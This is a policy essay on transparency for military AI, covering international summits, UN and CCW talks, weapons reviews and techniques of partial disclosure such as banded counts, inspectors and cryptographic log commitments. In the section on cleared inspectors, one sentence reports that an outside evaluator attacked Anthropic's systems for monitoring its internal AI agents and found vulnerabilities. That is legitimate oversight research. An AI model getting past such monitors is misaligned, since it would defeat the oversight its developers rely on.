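The Netherlands and South Korea started a parallel series of summits called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). About 60 states, including the United States and China, supported the call to action from the first summit, held in The Hague in February 2023. A similar number supported the "Blueprint for Action" from the Seoul summit in September 2024, though China did not. Both texts encouraged states to exchange good practices and lessons learned.

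At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final document, including Britain, France, Germany, Canada and Ukraine. The United States and China did not sign. The document was no more binding than the earlier ones, but it was more specific, and some governments were uneasy about endorsing concrete policies. Delegates also blamed the low number of signatures on strained relations between the United States and its European allies. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a prisoner's dilemma in which governments want responsible rules but don't want to restrict themselves while rivals move fast.

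One of the A Coruña document's 20 principles encourages states to share information on their national oversight arrangements "where consistent with national security". A state could follow this fully by describing who approves its AI systems and how, without saying what the systems do. The qualification is also unnecessary, because such information is harmless. Britain has already published its military AI procedure, JSP 936, and nobody has suggested that it helps an enemy.

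The number of supporters fell from 60 to 35 as the text grew more specific, which weakens the hope that principles will become duties over a few summits. But the drop may reflect the politics of early 2026 more than attitudes to disclosure, since the information clause is so undemanding.

### General Assembly resolutions

In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, its first on AI in the military domain, with only Russia and North Korea voting against. Russia has consistently wanted to keep the subject in the autonomous-weapons talks in Geneva, where decisions need consensus. The resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views, with a focus on "areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems". That focus includes targeting software, intelligence analysis and logistics, which the Geneva talks mostly leave out.

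The United Nations published the replies in a report the following year. States that replied gave their opinions on the opportunities and risks of military AI, but did not have to disclose whether they had any. Their submissions therefore can't be verified in the way that returns to the UN Register can, by comparing the reported figures with shipping records. A follow-up resolution in 2025 arranged informal exchanges in Geneva, which may help governments agree on terms but again included no request for data.

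The UN General Assembly could go further without a treaty, since it created the Register of Conventional Arms by resolution. Under an equivalent for military AI, states might report how many targeting systems they have in service, by broad type. Only 12 states reported their conventional weapon holdings in 2023, so few seem likely to respond.

### The autonomous-weapons talks

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers through separate protocols. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. In November 2025, 156 states supported a resolution on the subject in a UN General Assembly committee, and five, including the United States and Russia, voted against it. But the CCW decides by consensus, so one member can block the start of negotiations there however large the majority in favor.

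The Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva in November 2026. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, published its count of supporters halfway through. A clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed what happened to the wording over the last two days:

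- By Thursday evening, "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
- On Friday afternoon, a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to define.
- At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
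- By 3:30, after further Russian objections, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

The 128 parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status is open. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that they could not agree on a mandate for a binding ban. The Russian head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions to accept any negotiations. The United States has long argued that the existing laws of war are sufficient. Løvold openly favours a treaty, but Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition.

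A protocol might not have required much disclosure, since the debate was about which weapons to prohibit and how much human control to require. On information sharing, the CCW's expert group had agreed in 2019 only that "the voluntary exchange of best practices could be beneficial" when states review new weapons, and it qualified this with a reminder about national security and commercial secrets.

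The convention does, however, contain an older duty to report the use of weapons. Protocol V, adopted in 2003, deals with unexploded shells and bombs. Its parties must record, as far as practicable, where they used explosive ordnance. After active hostilities end, they must give that information without delay to whoever controls the land, subject to their legitimate security interests. The recipient may well be the former enemy. States accepted this because the information saves civilians and deminers, and because the location of past shelling has little military value once the fighting has stopped.

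An equivalent for targeting software might require an army to keep its records of AI-supported strikes and, after a war, hand over those on strikes that hit civilians. The comparison is imperfect because a shell buried in a field keeps killing people until somebody finds it, which makes the need for the information much more obvious. A targeting model may also stay in service after the war, with the same weaknesses. But the precedent shows that governments have accepted a duty to report how they used a weapon, and they did so in the same forum where they could not agree on the word "negotiate" in November.

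### Sharing weapons reviews

Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, obliges a state that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. About 175 states are parties to the protocol. The United States is not a party, but it reviews its weapons under its own policy. For a missile with an AI-guided seeker, reviewers would ask whether it can distinguish soldiers from civilians, whether its effects are predictable, and what conditions would change those answers.

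Reviewers need much of the same evidence as an outside overseer, including test results. But Article 36 doesn't require a state to publish a review, or even to reveal that it carried one out. Only a minority of the parties are known to review new weapons systematically. It is also unclear whether the duty covers decision-support systems. Article 36 applies to any "means or method of warfare", which could include software that influences the choice of targets. But a government can argue that the missile is the weapon and the software only helps someone aim it.

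Several states have proposed in the CCW talks that countries share more about their legal reviews of weapons. Australia published a description of its own process in 2018, and Argentina suggested a questionnaire through which states could compare theirs. Sharing methods reveals little sensitive information. For example, an army can tell another that it tests image recognition in snow, at night and against decoys without revealing how well its system did. Armies with small legal staffs could copy another army's list of review questions, and lawyers could notice if an ally never asks what happens after a software update.

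Parties to the same protocol may already have a partial legal duty to share methods, because Article 84 requires them to send each other the laws and regulations they adopt to apply it. A regulation setting up weapons reviews would seem to qualify, though an internal manual might not.

Sharing results is much harder. If a state disclosed that a system is lawful only in open country, an enemy could respond by moving into a town. States could share only the conclusion, such as "approved with restrictions", but without the restrictions this would mostly serve as advertising. And since reviews normally happen before a weapon enters service, even a fully published review wouldn't show how often an army used the weapon or what went wrong.

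### The US-China incident channel

*中美建立AI对话机制背景* (2026), an article on the Chinese business and technology site Huxiu, summarises a CNN report of 18 September 2026 that US forces nearly boarded a Chinese cargo ship because of a false intelligence report produced with AI. In the spring, during the war with Iran, an intelligence analyst at US Special Operations Command used an AI chatbot to study the ship, which was in the Middle East. The resulting report stated that the ship was carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran. Aircraft were in the air and troops had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found that it was baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and a Chinese spokesperson said they did not know about the incident.

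A week later, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI and "a bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both official versions, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". Huxiu links the channel to the cargo ship because trade negotiators met in New York two days after the CNN story. Neither government has linked the two, and such a meeting takes more than two days to arrange, so the dates are weak evidence of a link.

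The cargo ship is still a good test of the channel. If troops had boarded the ship, a quick call explaining that a software error was the cause might have prevented a confrontation between the two navies. But nothing published so far would have required the United States to make the call. According to Huxiu, the channel was still only a concept in late September. The two sides had not settled which incidents were serious enough to report or who would decide, and China wanted to avoid a threshold that one side could define alone. The United States could easily leave out an error that a senior analyst caught in time, and it would be embarrassing to report one to the country whose ship was nearly boarded.

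A hotline is also useful only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the US shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in the title of *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking". Regular test calls would be an easy way to start one.

The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, but accounts of the conversation differ. Catherine Thorbecke's December column *The AI arms race has a new front* reports that Trump spoke of agreement on "joint guardrails" without giving details, while the Chinese account was that AI should stay "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's November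 report *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks.

The reported understanding of 2026 is a weak commitment because it was oral and only one side has reported it, though Bessent may well have described the conversation correctly. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put this in writing. The 2026 understanding is broader and much vaguer, since even an analyst who clicks "accept" on each of Maven's suggestions is involved in the decision. Neither country would have to tell the other how its analysts work, so neither could know whether the other was keeping to the understanding.

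### The Paris Call

Six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web's article *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

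The alerts could help an army indirectly, by warning it of a fault that a supplier had found in civilian use. None of the reported commitments would have an army share information with anyone else. The American government's absence matters because three signatories, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, have supplied it with AI for military or intelligence work and may depend on it to learn of failures on classified networks.

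### Principles and duties

None of the texts on military AI specifies what a state must report, to whom and when, so none of them contains a duty to report use.

| Text | Strongest wording on information | Reports of military use |
|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration | States release "appropriate information" on implementation | No |
| A Coruña document | States share oversight arrangements if security allows | No |
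| Resolution 79/239 | States send in their views | No |
| CCW decision of 2026 | States "elaborate" an instrument | None yet |
| Article 36 | States review new weapons | No |
| US-China channel | The two governments communicate about incidents | Perhaps, but with no agreed threshold |
| Paris Call | Signatories share alerts about serious incidents | No |

The US-China channel comes closest because an incident is a specific event that a state either reports or doesn't. The Political Declaration would be the easiest to improve. Its endorsers have already promised to release information, so they could agree on a short yearly form without negotiating a new treaty. Each state might report how many AI targeting systems it has in service, whether each has passed a legal review, and how many serious incidents it has recorded. China and Russia would not fill in the form, and some endorsers would forget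 to submit it.

The form should require a nil report, as the UN Register does. A government with no incidents would then have to write "none" and sign it, instead of leaving outsiders to guess what its silence meant. Nobody would inspect the answer, and the Soviet forms on biological weapons show that a signed answer can be unreliable. But if a story like the one about the cargo ship came out later, other governments could compare it with what the state had written for that year.

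## Methods of partial disclosure

A government filling in a yearly form on its military AI would have to decide, for each entry, whether to give an exact figure, give an approximate one, delay the figure or leave the entry blank. The United States has tried most methods of partial disclosure on surveillance and air strikes, two subjects about as sensitive as AI targeting.

### Counts in bands

An agency can publish a count in bands by replacing the exact number with a range fixed in advance. An army with 40 AI deployments might report "25 to 49". One more deployment would usually leave the published figure unchanged, so a rival watching for small changes would learn little.

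The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 applies this method to technology and telephone companies that receive secret national-security orders to hand over customer data. A company may publish how many orders it received, but only in one of four formats. The most detailed format separates the orders by type, in bands of 1,000. The narrowest bands are 100 wide, but a company that chooses them must combine all the types, cover a whole year and wait at least another year before publishing. Letting a company use several formats would weaken the protection. If it reported the same number as "0 to 99" and as "50 to 149", readers would know it was between 50 and 99.

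The lowest band in every format starts at zero, so a company that has received no orders reports the same band as one that has received 99. In 2014, before the act passed, Twitter sent the FBI a draft report that gave more exact numbers and would have let it say when it had received no orders of a certain kind. The FBI replied that the figures were classified, and Twitter sued. In 2023 a federal appeals court ruled for the government, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2024. The appeals judges accepted that the rule restricted speech because of its content, which normally makes a restriction hard to defend. But classified evidence, which Twitter's lawyers could not see, persuaded them that exact numbers would help foreign adversaries work out which services the government was watching.

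This is the mosaic argument again, but here the government could describe the secret. If the number of orders a small messaging service received went from zero to five, a spy using it would have good reason to switch. The argument is less convincing for a company that receives thousands of orders. The ruling also suggests that an AI company could not rely on the First Amendment to protect it if it published how often an intelligence agency used its model.

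The US government publishes exact totals for its own surveillance. Section 702 lets US intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies without a warrant. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from ODNI, which oversees those agencies, lists 349,823 foreign targets under Section 702 in 2025, up from nearly 300,000 in 2024. An army with six targeting systems couldn't hide them in a total that large, so it would need to publish a range instead of an exact number.

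An army that reports counts in bands can game them by merging ten tools into one "platform" to stay in a lower band, or by choosing bands too wide to be informative. A band of "0 to 999 targeting systems", for example, might well cover every army in the world. For waivers and serious incidents, zero should be its own band, because the difference between none and one matters more than the difference between six and seven.

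### Delayed release

An agency can also publish a complete document after a fixed delay, for example once the army has replaced the model that the document describes.

Since 2024 the US government has had 180 days to review important opinions of its surveillance court for release. Judging by the dates in ODNI's report, agencies seem to use nearly all of that time. They released an opinion of 18 March 2025 after 178 days and one of 20 February 2025 after 180. The deadline seems to prompt the releases, so a rule that allowed release "when circumstances permit" would probably lead to much longer waits.

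A delay can also last until after the decision that the information should have influenced. The American Prospect (2026) reported in May that the court had ordered agencies to re-engineer tools that filter Section 702 data for information on Americans. The opinion was still classified, and the public knew of the order from unclassified talking points that the New York Times had obtained. Congress was then deciding whether to renew the law. It failed to act, and Section 702 expired in June, as CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) reported. (Collection has continued under a one-year certification that the court approved in March, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), and Congress had still not settled the renewal by mid-November.)

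A delayed report on a targeting system's first year could arrive after the war and the next budget vote. A better rule would set a maximum delay and shorten it whenever the legislature is about to vote on the programme.

### A public summary with a classified annex

An agency can write one full report and divide it into a public part and an annex for cleared readers. The EU's closed register for police and border forces is a version of this with hardly any public part. The obvious way to abuse this method is to put everything of interest in the annex.

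The United States has tried several forms of partial disclosure in its reporting on civilian casualties. In July 2016 President Obama ordered a yearly public count of strikes on terrorist targets outside war zones, with estimates of the combatants and civilians killed. The order covered the whole government, including the CIA. The first release reported 473 strikes and 64 to 116 civilian deaths from 2009 to 2015, while outside groups estimated about 200 to about 900 civilian deaths. The release gave only seven-year totals, without dates or places, so nobody could compare the government's account of a particular strike with that of local residents.

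The Trump administration did not publish the count due in May 2018, and in March 2019 President Trump revoked that part of the order. Congress restored a similar count by law later that year, but only until 2022, according to the Center for Civilians in Conflict's *Reference Guide*.

Section 1057 of the defence policy law for fiscal year 2018 has lasted longer, though it covers only the military. The Department of Defense's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection With United States Military Operations* (2019) reprints its text. By 1 May each year, the Secretary of Defense must list every operation confirmed, or reasonably suspected, to have caused civilian casualties, with its date, place and type and the numbers killed and injured. As with the notices of waivers for autonomous weapons, these details must appear in an unclassified part, though the department may add a classified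 annex. The department must publish the unclassified part when it goes to Congress, unless the Secretary certifies in writing that publication would threaten national security.

Human Rights First's *Pentagon Civilian Casualties Report Contains Glaring Gaps* (2018) criticised the first report under section 1057 for giving only lump totals and leaving 450 allegations from 2017 unassessed. Congress tightened the law in 2018, and the 2019 edition listed 170 separate incidents in Iraq and Syria during 2017, including an air strike in Mosul on 17 March that killed 105 civilians. It put civilian deaths in those two countries in 2017 at 793, whereas the first report had given about 500 for all theatres. The 2019 edition cost about $37,400 to prepare.

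The Pentagon has published the date, place and death toll of individual air strikes within about two years, so a yearly count of AI incidents seems unlikely to be too dangerous to publish. The department withheld only the number of enemy combatants killed, arguing that body counts can mislead, as they did in Vietnam. That view is reasonable, but the law still requires the number.

The Pentagon's report for 2025 lists 153 civilians killed and 243 injured, all in three air strikes in Yemen. The 2024 figure was two deaths, according to Thairath Online's *Pentagon Reveals US Military Operations Killed 153 Civilians in 2025* (2026). The Intercept's *Total Whitewash* (2026) compares the Pentagon's figures with those from outside sources.

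| | Pentagon's figure for 2025 | Outside figure |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians killed in Yemen | 153 | At least 238 (Yemen Data Project) |
| Civilians injured in Yemen | 243 | 467 (Yemen Data Project) |
| Civilians killed in strikes on boats in the Caribbean and Pacific | 0 | More than 120 |

The gap for Yemen may narrow, because Central Command was still assessing 15 other incidents there. The disagreement over the boats is about who counts as a civilian. The department leaves out people who lost their protection "by engaging in hostilities", and the administration calls the dead "narcoterrorists". But according to The Intercept, a senior officer said in a classified briefing that some of the people killed in the first boat strike might have been victims of human trafficking. The public report does not mention that doubt.

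The 2025 edition also swaps two figures for a strike near Saada. The table gives 68 killed and 47 injured, but the paragraph below it gives 47 killed and 68 injured. Only the table's figures add up to 153. Any reader of a public report can catch such an error, which is one advantage over a report that a few busy people read in a secure room.

Some entries also come very late. The edition adds a January 2018 ground raid in Iraq that killed eight civilians, more than eight years after it happened, which shows that the duty to update old figures works, but slowly.

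### A cleared inspector

An inspector with a security clearance examines the records and questions the staff, then issues a finding that can be public even if the evidence stays secret. The inspector can check whether a count is correct when it is secret or published only as a range, which readers can't do. AI companies have already let outsiders do similar work. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein, of the evaluation group METR, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

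In 2024 Congress ordered the Justice Department's inspector general to examine how the FBI searches Section 702 data for Americans' communications. The inspector general published *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* in 2025. Roll Call's *Watchdog finds fewer noncompliant FBI searches under Section 702* (2025) reported its main finding, that searches that broke the rules had been "significantly reduced", a claim that would have had little credibility coming from the FBI itself.

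But some searches left no proper record. According to Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*, FBI agents had a filter tool that listed everyone in contact with a foreign target and let them read a chosen person's messages. The FBI didn't treat this as a search, so it didn't count or audit these uses. Justice Department lawyers noticed in August 2024, and the FBI disabled the tool in early 2025. The department then told the surveillance court that it had no access to the historical data needed to check whether those searches were lawful, which means an independent inspector couldn't check them either.

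A May 2026 report by the Pentagon's inspector general, quoted in The Intercept (2026), found that parts of the department had stopped funding the data system for civilian harm and had lost or reassigned many of the people who worked on it. Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector's Report* describes the findings as violations of policy and federal law. The inspector general could make and publish these findings but could not order anyone to restore the funding.

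The executive branch can undermine inspection by narrowing what the inspector may examine, failing to maintain the records or replacing the inspector. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general along with more than a dozen other inspectors general. An inspector of military AI would be better protected from such interference working for the legislature, as GAO's auditors do.

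### A cryptographic commitment

A cryptographic commitment lets an army fix the contents of a log today without showing it to anyone, and prove later that nobody has changed it. It relies on a hash function, the calculation that produces the short code, or digital fingerprint, of a file. The steps are simple:

1. The army keeps a log, *m*, and generates a long random number, *r*, called a salt.
2. It joins the two and computes the code *c* = H(*r* ‖ *m*), where H is the hash function.
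3. It publishes *c* and keeps *r* and *m* secret.
4. Later it gives *r* and *m* to an inspector, who repeats the calculation and checks that the result is *c*.

With a good hash function, nobody can in practice find a different log that produces the same code. The salt prevents a rival from guessing the log's contents. Without it, if the log contained only a number of incidents between 0 and 1,000, a rival could compute all 1,001 possible codes in well under a second and see which one matched. With a salt of 256 random bits, the rival would also have to guess which of 2²⁵⁶ possible salts was used, which is infeasible.

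An army can disclose its log of AI use one entry at a time. It can hash each entry with its own random value, called a salt, to produce a code, then hash the codes together in pairs, repeating this until a single code remains. It publishes only that code. To prove that one entry was in a log of 1,024, it would reveal the entry, its salt and ten other codes, one for each round of pairing (2¹⁰ = 1,024). The other 1,023 entries would stay secret.

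In 2019 Sébastien Philippe, Alexander Glaser and Edward Felten proposed a similar method for nuclear declarations, with North Korea as their example. A state would commit to a full list of its sites at the start of negotiations and reveal the entries step by step. There is no comparable public record of an army using the method for AI, so it is much less tested than the others.

A commitment proves that the log hasn't changed since the army published the code, but not that the log was complete or true. If analysts never recorded a false detection, the army can commit to the log, open it a year later and still pass the check. It could also prepare two logs, publish a code for each and open the more flattering one, or avoid opening a log by claiming to have lost the salt. The rules would therefore have to allow only one code per period, in one public register, and treat a failure to open the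 log as a violation.

The codes should also come out daily, before anyone knows which strikes will become controversial. If Central Command had published a daily code for its targeting log from the start of the war with Iran, investigators of the strike on the school in Minab could check whether anyone had edited the relevant entries afterwards. They could also partly test whether the log was complete by demanding the entries for strikes that journalists had documented.

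### Forty deployments and four recipients

The numbers in this example are invented. An armed force had 40 AI model deployments last year, six of them in targeting. It granted three waivers of required tests, two of them for targeting systems. It recorded 11 incidents, of which eight were in office and logistics software and three were false detections in targeting. One of the false detections led to a strike on the wrong building that killed people inside.

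| | The public | A cleared committee | An inspector | A treaty partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployments | "25 to 49" | All 40, with models and purposes | Logs of all 40 | Nothing |
| Targeting systems | "1 to 9" | Six, with error rates by conditions | Test data and logs | Six, by broad type |
| Waivers | "1 to 9" | Three, with reasons and end dates | The signed papers, and interviews | Nothing |
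| Incidents | "10 to 24", plus the date, place and toll of the strike | A summary of all 11 | Full records | The number of fatal ones |
| Commitments | Daily codes | Daily codes | The salts, to check any entry | Daily codes, and one old entry opened a year |
| Timing | Six months after the year ends | Quarterly, and within 72 hours for waivers | At any time | Yearly |

The public version meets most of the objection about countermeasures, because an enemy can't work out from "1 to 9" where any system fails. It also avoids much of the mosaic problem because it is late and vague, and it leaves out the suppliers' names. The table lists the strike individually because section 1057 already requires this for American strikes that kill civilians. Congress could get part of this table by adding a column to the existing casualty list to show whether an AI system had identified or recommended the target.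 The public version doesn't address the complaint that rivals disclose nothing in return. Voters also can't tell whether there were three waivers or nine, or whether they concerned chatbots or weapons.

Those details go to the committee, which can see that two of the three waivers were for targeting. Few people read this version, so the risk of helping an enemy is small. The armed force also doesn't have to wait for permission before using a system. The 72-hour deadline for waivers comes from Malik and colleagues. The constitutional objection still stands, because a president could claim the right to withhold the error rates. Deeks's worry that the members won't understand what they receive also remains.

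Neither the public nor the committee can know whether 40 is the true number. Inspecting a small random sample of units, as with New START's inspections, works fairly well as a check. If five of the force's 50 units each run one unreported targeting model, an inspector who visits ten units chosen at random has about a 69 percent chance of finding at least one of those models.

If the inspector then publishes one sentence on whether the year's figures were accurate, the bands become much more believable without revealing any more secrets. The visits take up the units' time, so the objection about slowing the army down has some merit here. The executive may also resist giving an outsider access to its most secret networks.

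The treaty partner receives the least information and has to provide the same in return, which answers the objection about reciprocity. The partner could still learn how to defeat a system from an opened entry, so the armed force should open only entries about models it no longer uses. The partner also can't check that the armed force has six targeting systems rather than ten, unless the two states agree on a question narrow enough for managed access to answer.

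### How a scheme can fail

All these methods depend on what the reporting agency decides to count. The FBI disclosed up to 3.4 million searches for Americans' communications in 2021 and 57,094 in 2023. Some of the fall was real, because the FBI changed its systems so that agents no longer searched Section 702 data by default. But the FBI also switched from counting every search to counting each distinct search term once. Its later totals, 5,518 for 2024 and 7,413 for 2025, leave out searches made with the filter tool.

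ODNI does at least explain its counting rules in detail, so readers can allow for the strange ones. For example, if FBI staff run 50 searches as one batch and even one concerns an American, all 50 count as searches for Americans.

An army could similarly call Maven one deployment or a hundred, or decide that a false detection isn't an incident if an analyst rejects it. In the invented example, counting all the office tools as one platform would reduce 40 deployments to seven. The legislature should therefore write the main definitions, and an army that changes a counting rule should have to recalculate its figures for earlier years.

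Counts of investigations are especially unreliable. In May 2026 Admiral Cooper told senators that there was "one active civilian casualty investigation from the 13,629 munitions" used against Iran. The monitoring group Airwars had recorded reports of civilian harm every day from 28 February to 8 April. A source told The Intercept that Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one. A command with fewer people to open cases can appear to cause less harm, so any count of AI incidents should also include unexamined allegations.

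Failing to disclose also has to have consequences. The casualty report for 2025 was due on 1 May 2026 and reached Congress on 11 August. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, complained of the delay in *Reed Statement on DOD Civilian Casualty Report* and demanded a firm date for a separate report on Minab. The law sets no penalty that would have forced the department to report sooner. The casualty report also gives no breakdown of men, women and children for the Yemen strikes, although Congress added that requirement in 2022.

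In the defence policy law for fiscal year 2022, Congress withheld a quarter of one operating budget of the Secretary of Defense's office until the department issued an overdue policy on civilian harm. The department didn't issue its instruction on the subject until December 2023, more than a year after that fiscal year had ended, so the threat seems to have had little effect. An automatic penalty tied more closely to the activity might work better, such as having all of an army's waivers expire if its yearly report is more than 30 days late.

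The last requirement is a log that the reporting unit can't quietly stop keeping. The Intercept reported in July that the Pentagon's centre for civilian protection had shrunk from 40 staff to nine during 2025 and that the department had scrapped a database of civilian-harm records. Targeting software can automatically record its own suggestions and the operators' responses, so keeping a log takes little extra work. A law could require an army to store a second copy with the inspector, where a budget cut in the targeting unit wouldn't affect it.

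The same article reports that the Pentagon is developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments of civilian harm. This could help with the backlog, and similar tools could let a small inspectorate search millions of log entries. But the assistant would itself be an AI deployment that belongs on the list, and someone outside the department would need to test how often it dismisses true reports.
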